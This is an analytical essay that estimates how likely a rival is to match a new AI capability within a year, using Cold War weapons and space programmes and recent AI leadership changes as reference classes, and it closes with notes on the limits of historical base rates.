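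Suppose one developer reaches an important new AI capability, and we want to estimate the probability that another matches it within 12 months. One reference class is the Cold War weapons and space programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union. One country matched the other within a year in putting a satellite and a person into orbit, but not in building an atomic bomb or an intercontinental missile, or in landing people on the Moon. The hydrogen bomb counts as matched within a year only on a loose definition.

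The other reference class is recent AI. Google and OpenAI repeatedly took the lead from each other on Epoch AI's index between November 2025 and March 2026. Each of the three leads that began and ended in that period lasted less than three months.

With so few cases, the raw proportions are too extreme. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If *k* of *n* leads ended within a year, the estimate is

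P = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Reference class | Matched within 12 months | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and space, strict hydrogen bomb | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Weapons and space, loose hydrogen bomb | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Recent AI, counted as one episode | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Recent AI, counted as three leads | 3 of 3 | 80% |

The answer ranges from 38 to 80 per cent, even though nobody disputes the dates. For the AI class, I trust 67 per cent more than 80, because the lead changed three times in four months between the same two companies, which is closer to one case than to three.

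 The Cold War cases have the same weakness, since the same two countries appear in all of them.

The better class to use depends on how the new capability arrives. If it comes from a larger version of a known method, the recent AI leads are the better guide, because competitors will already be doing similar work. The Cold War programmes are a closer comparison if it comes from a secret discovery or from a project with far more chips than anyone else. Giving the two classes' figures, 67 and 38 per cent, equal weight produces a forecast of about 52 per cent, but that weighting is a judgement about AI that can't be derived from counting past leads.

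### What history can inform

The historical record can still give a range for how long a lead might last. Past leads have lasted from a few weeks to several years, so a plan carries a large risk if it depends on the leader keeping a two-year advantage or on rivals always catching up within months.

Cost also helps to predict the number of contenders, because expensive projects have had few. Five powers attempted an atomic bomb, and two attempted a Moon landing. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, which is about as many contenders as the cost would suggest. If someone found a much cheaper way to develop AI, these historical cases would no longer be relevant.

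The first non-stop Atlantic flight shows how a sudden jump in performance can be foreseen. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean. When their range became sufficient in 1919, years of improvement in speed showed up in the crossing record all at once, and the fastest crossing became about four times as fast as the best liner's. People could see this coming if they followed the range of aeroplanes, but not if they watched only the crossing record. Those who want warning of an AI capability should likewise measure the separate abilities it requires, as well as the final task.

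History is little help in predicting when advanced AI will arrive. When Groves's 34 months began, physicists already knew about fission and could list most of the remaining steps. In 1937 fission was still undiscovered, and Szilard and Fermi could not have used any base rate to predict that the bomb was eight years away. Some AI researchers think their field is now where nuclear physics was in 1942, with mainly engineering left to do. Others think it is still at the 1937 stage, before a discovery as basic as fission. The two groups' forecasts for AI can differ by decades even if they agree on every date in the history of the bomb.
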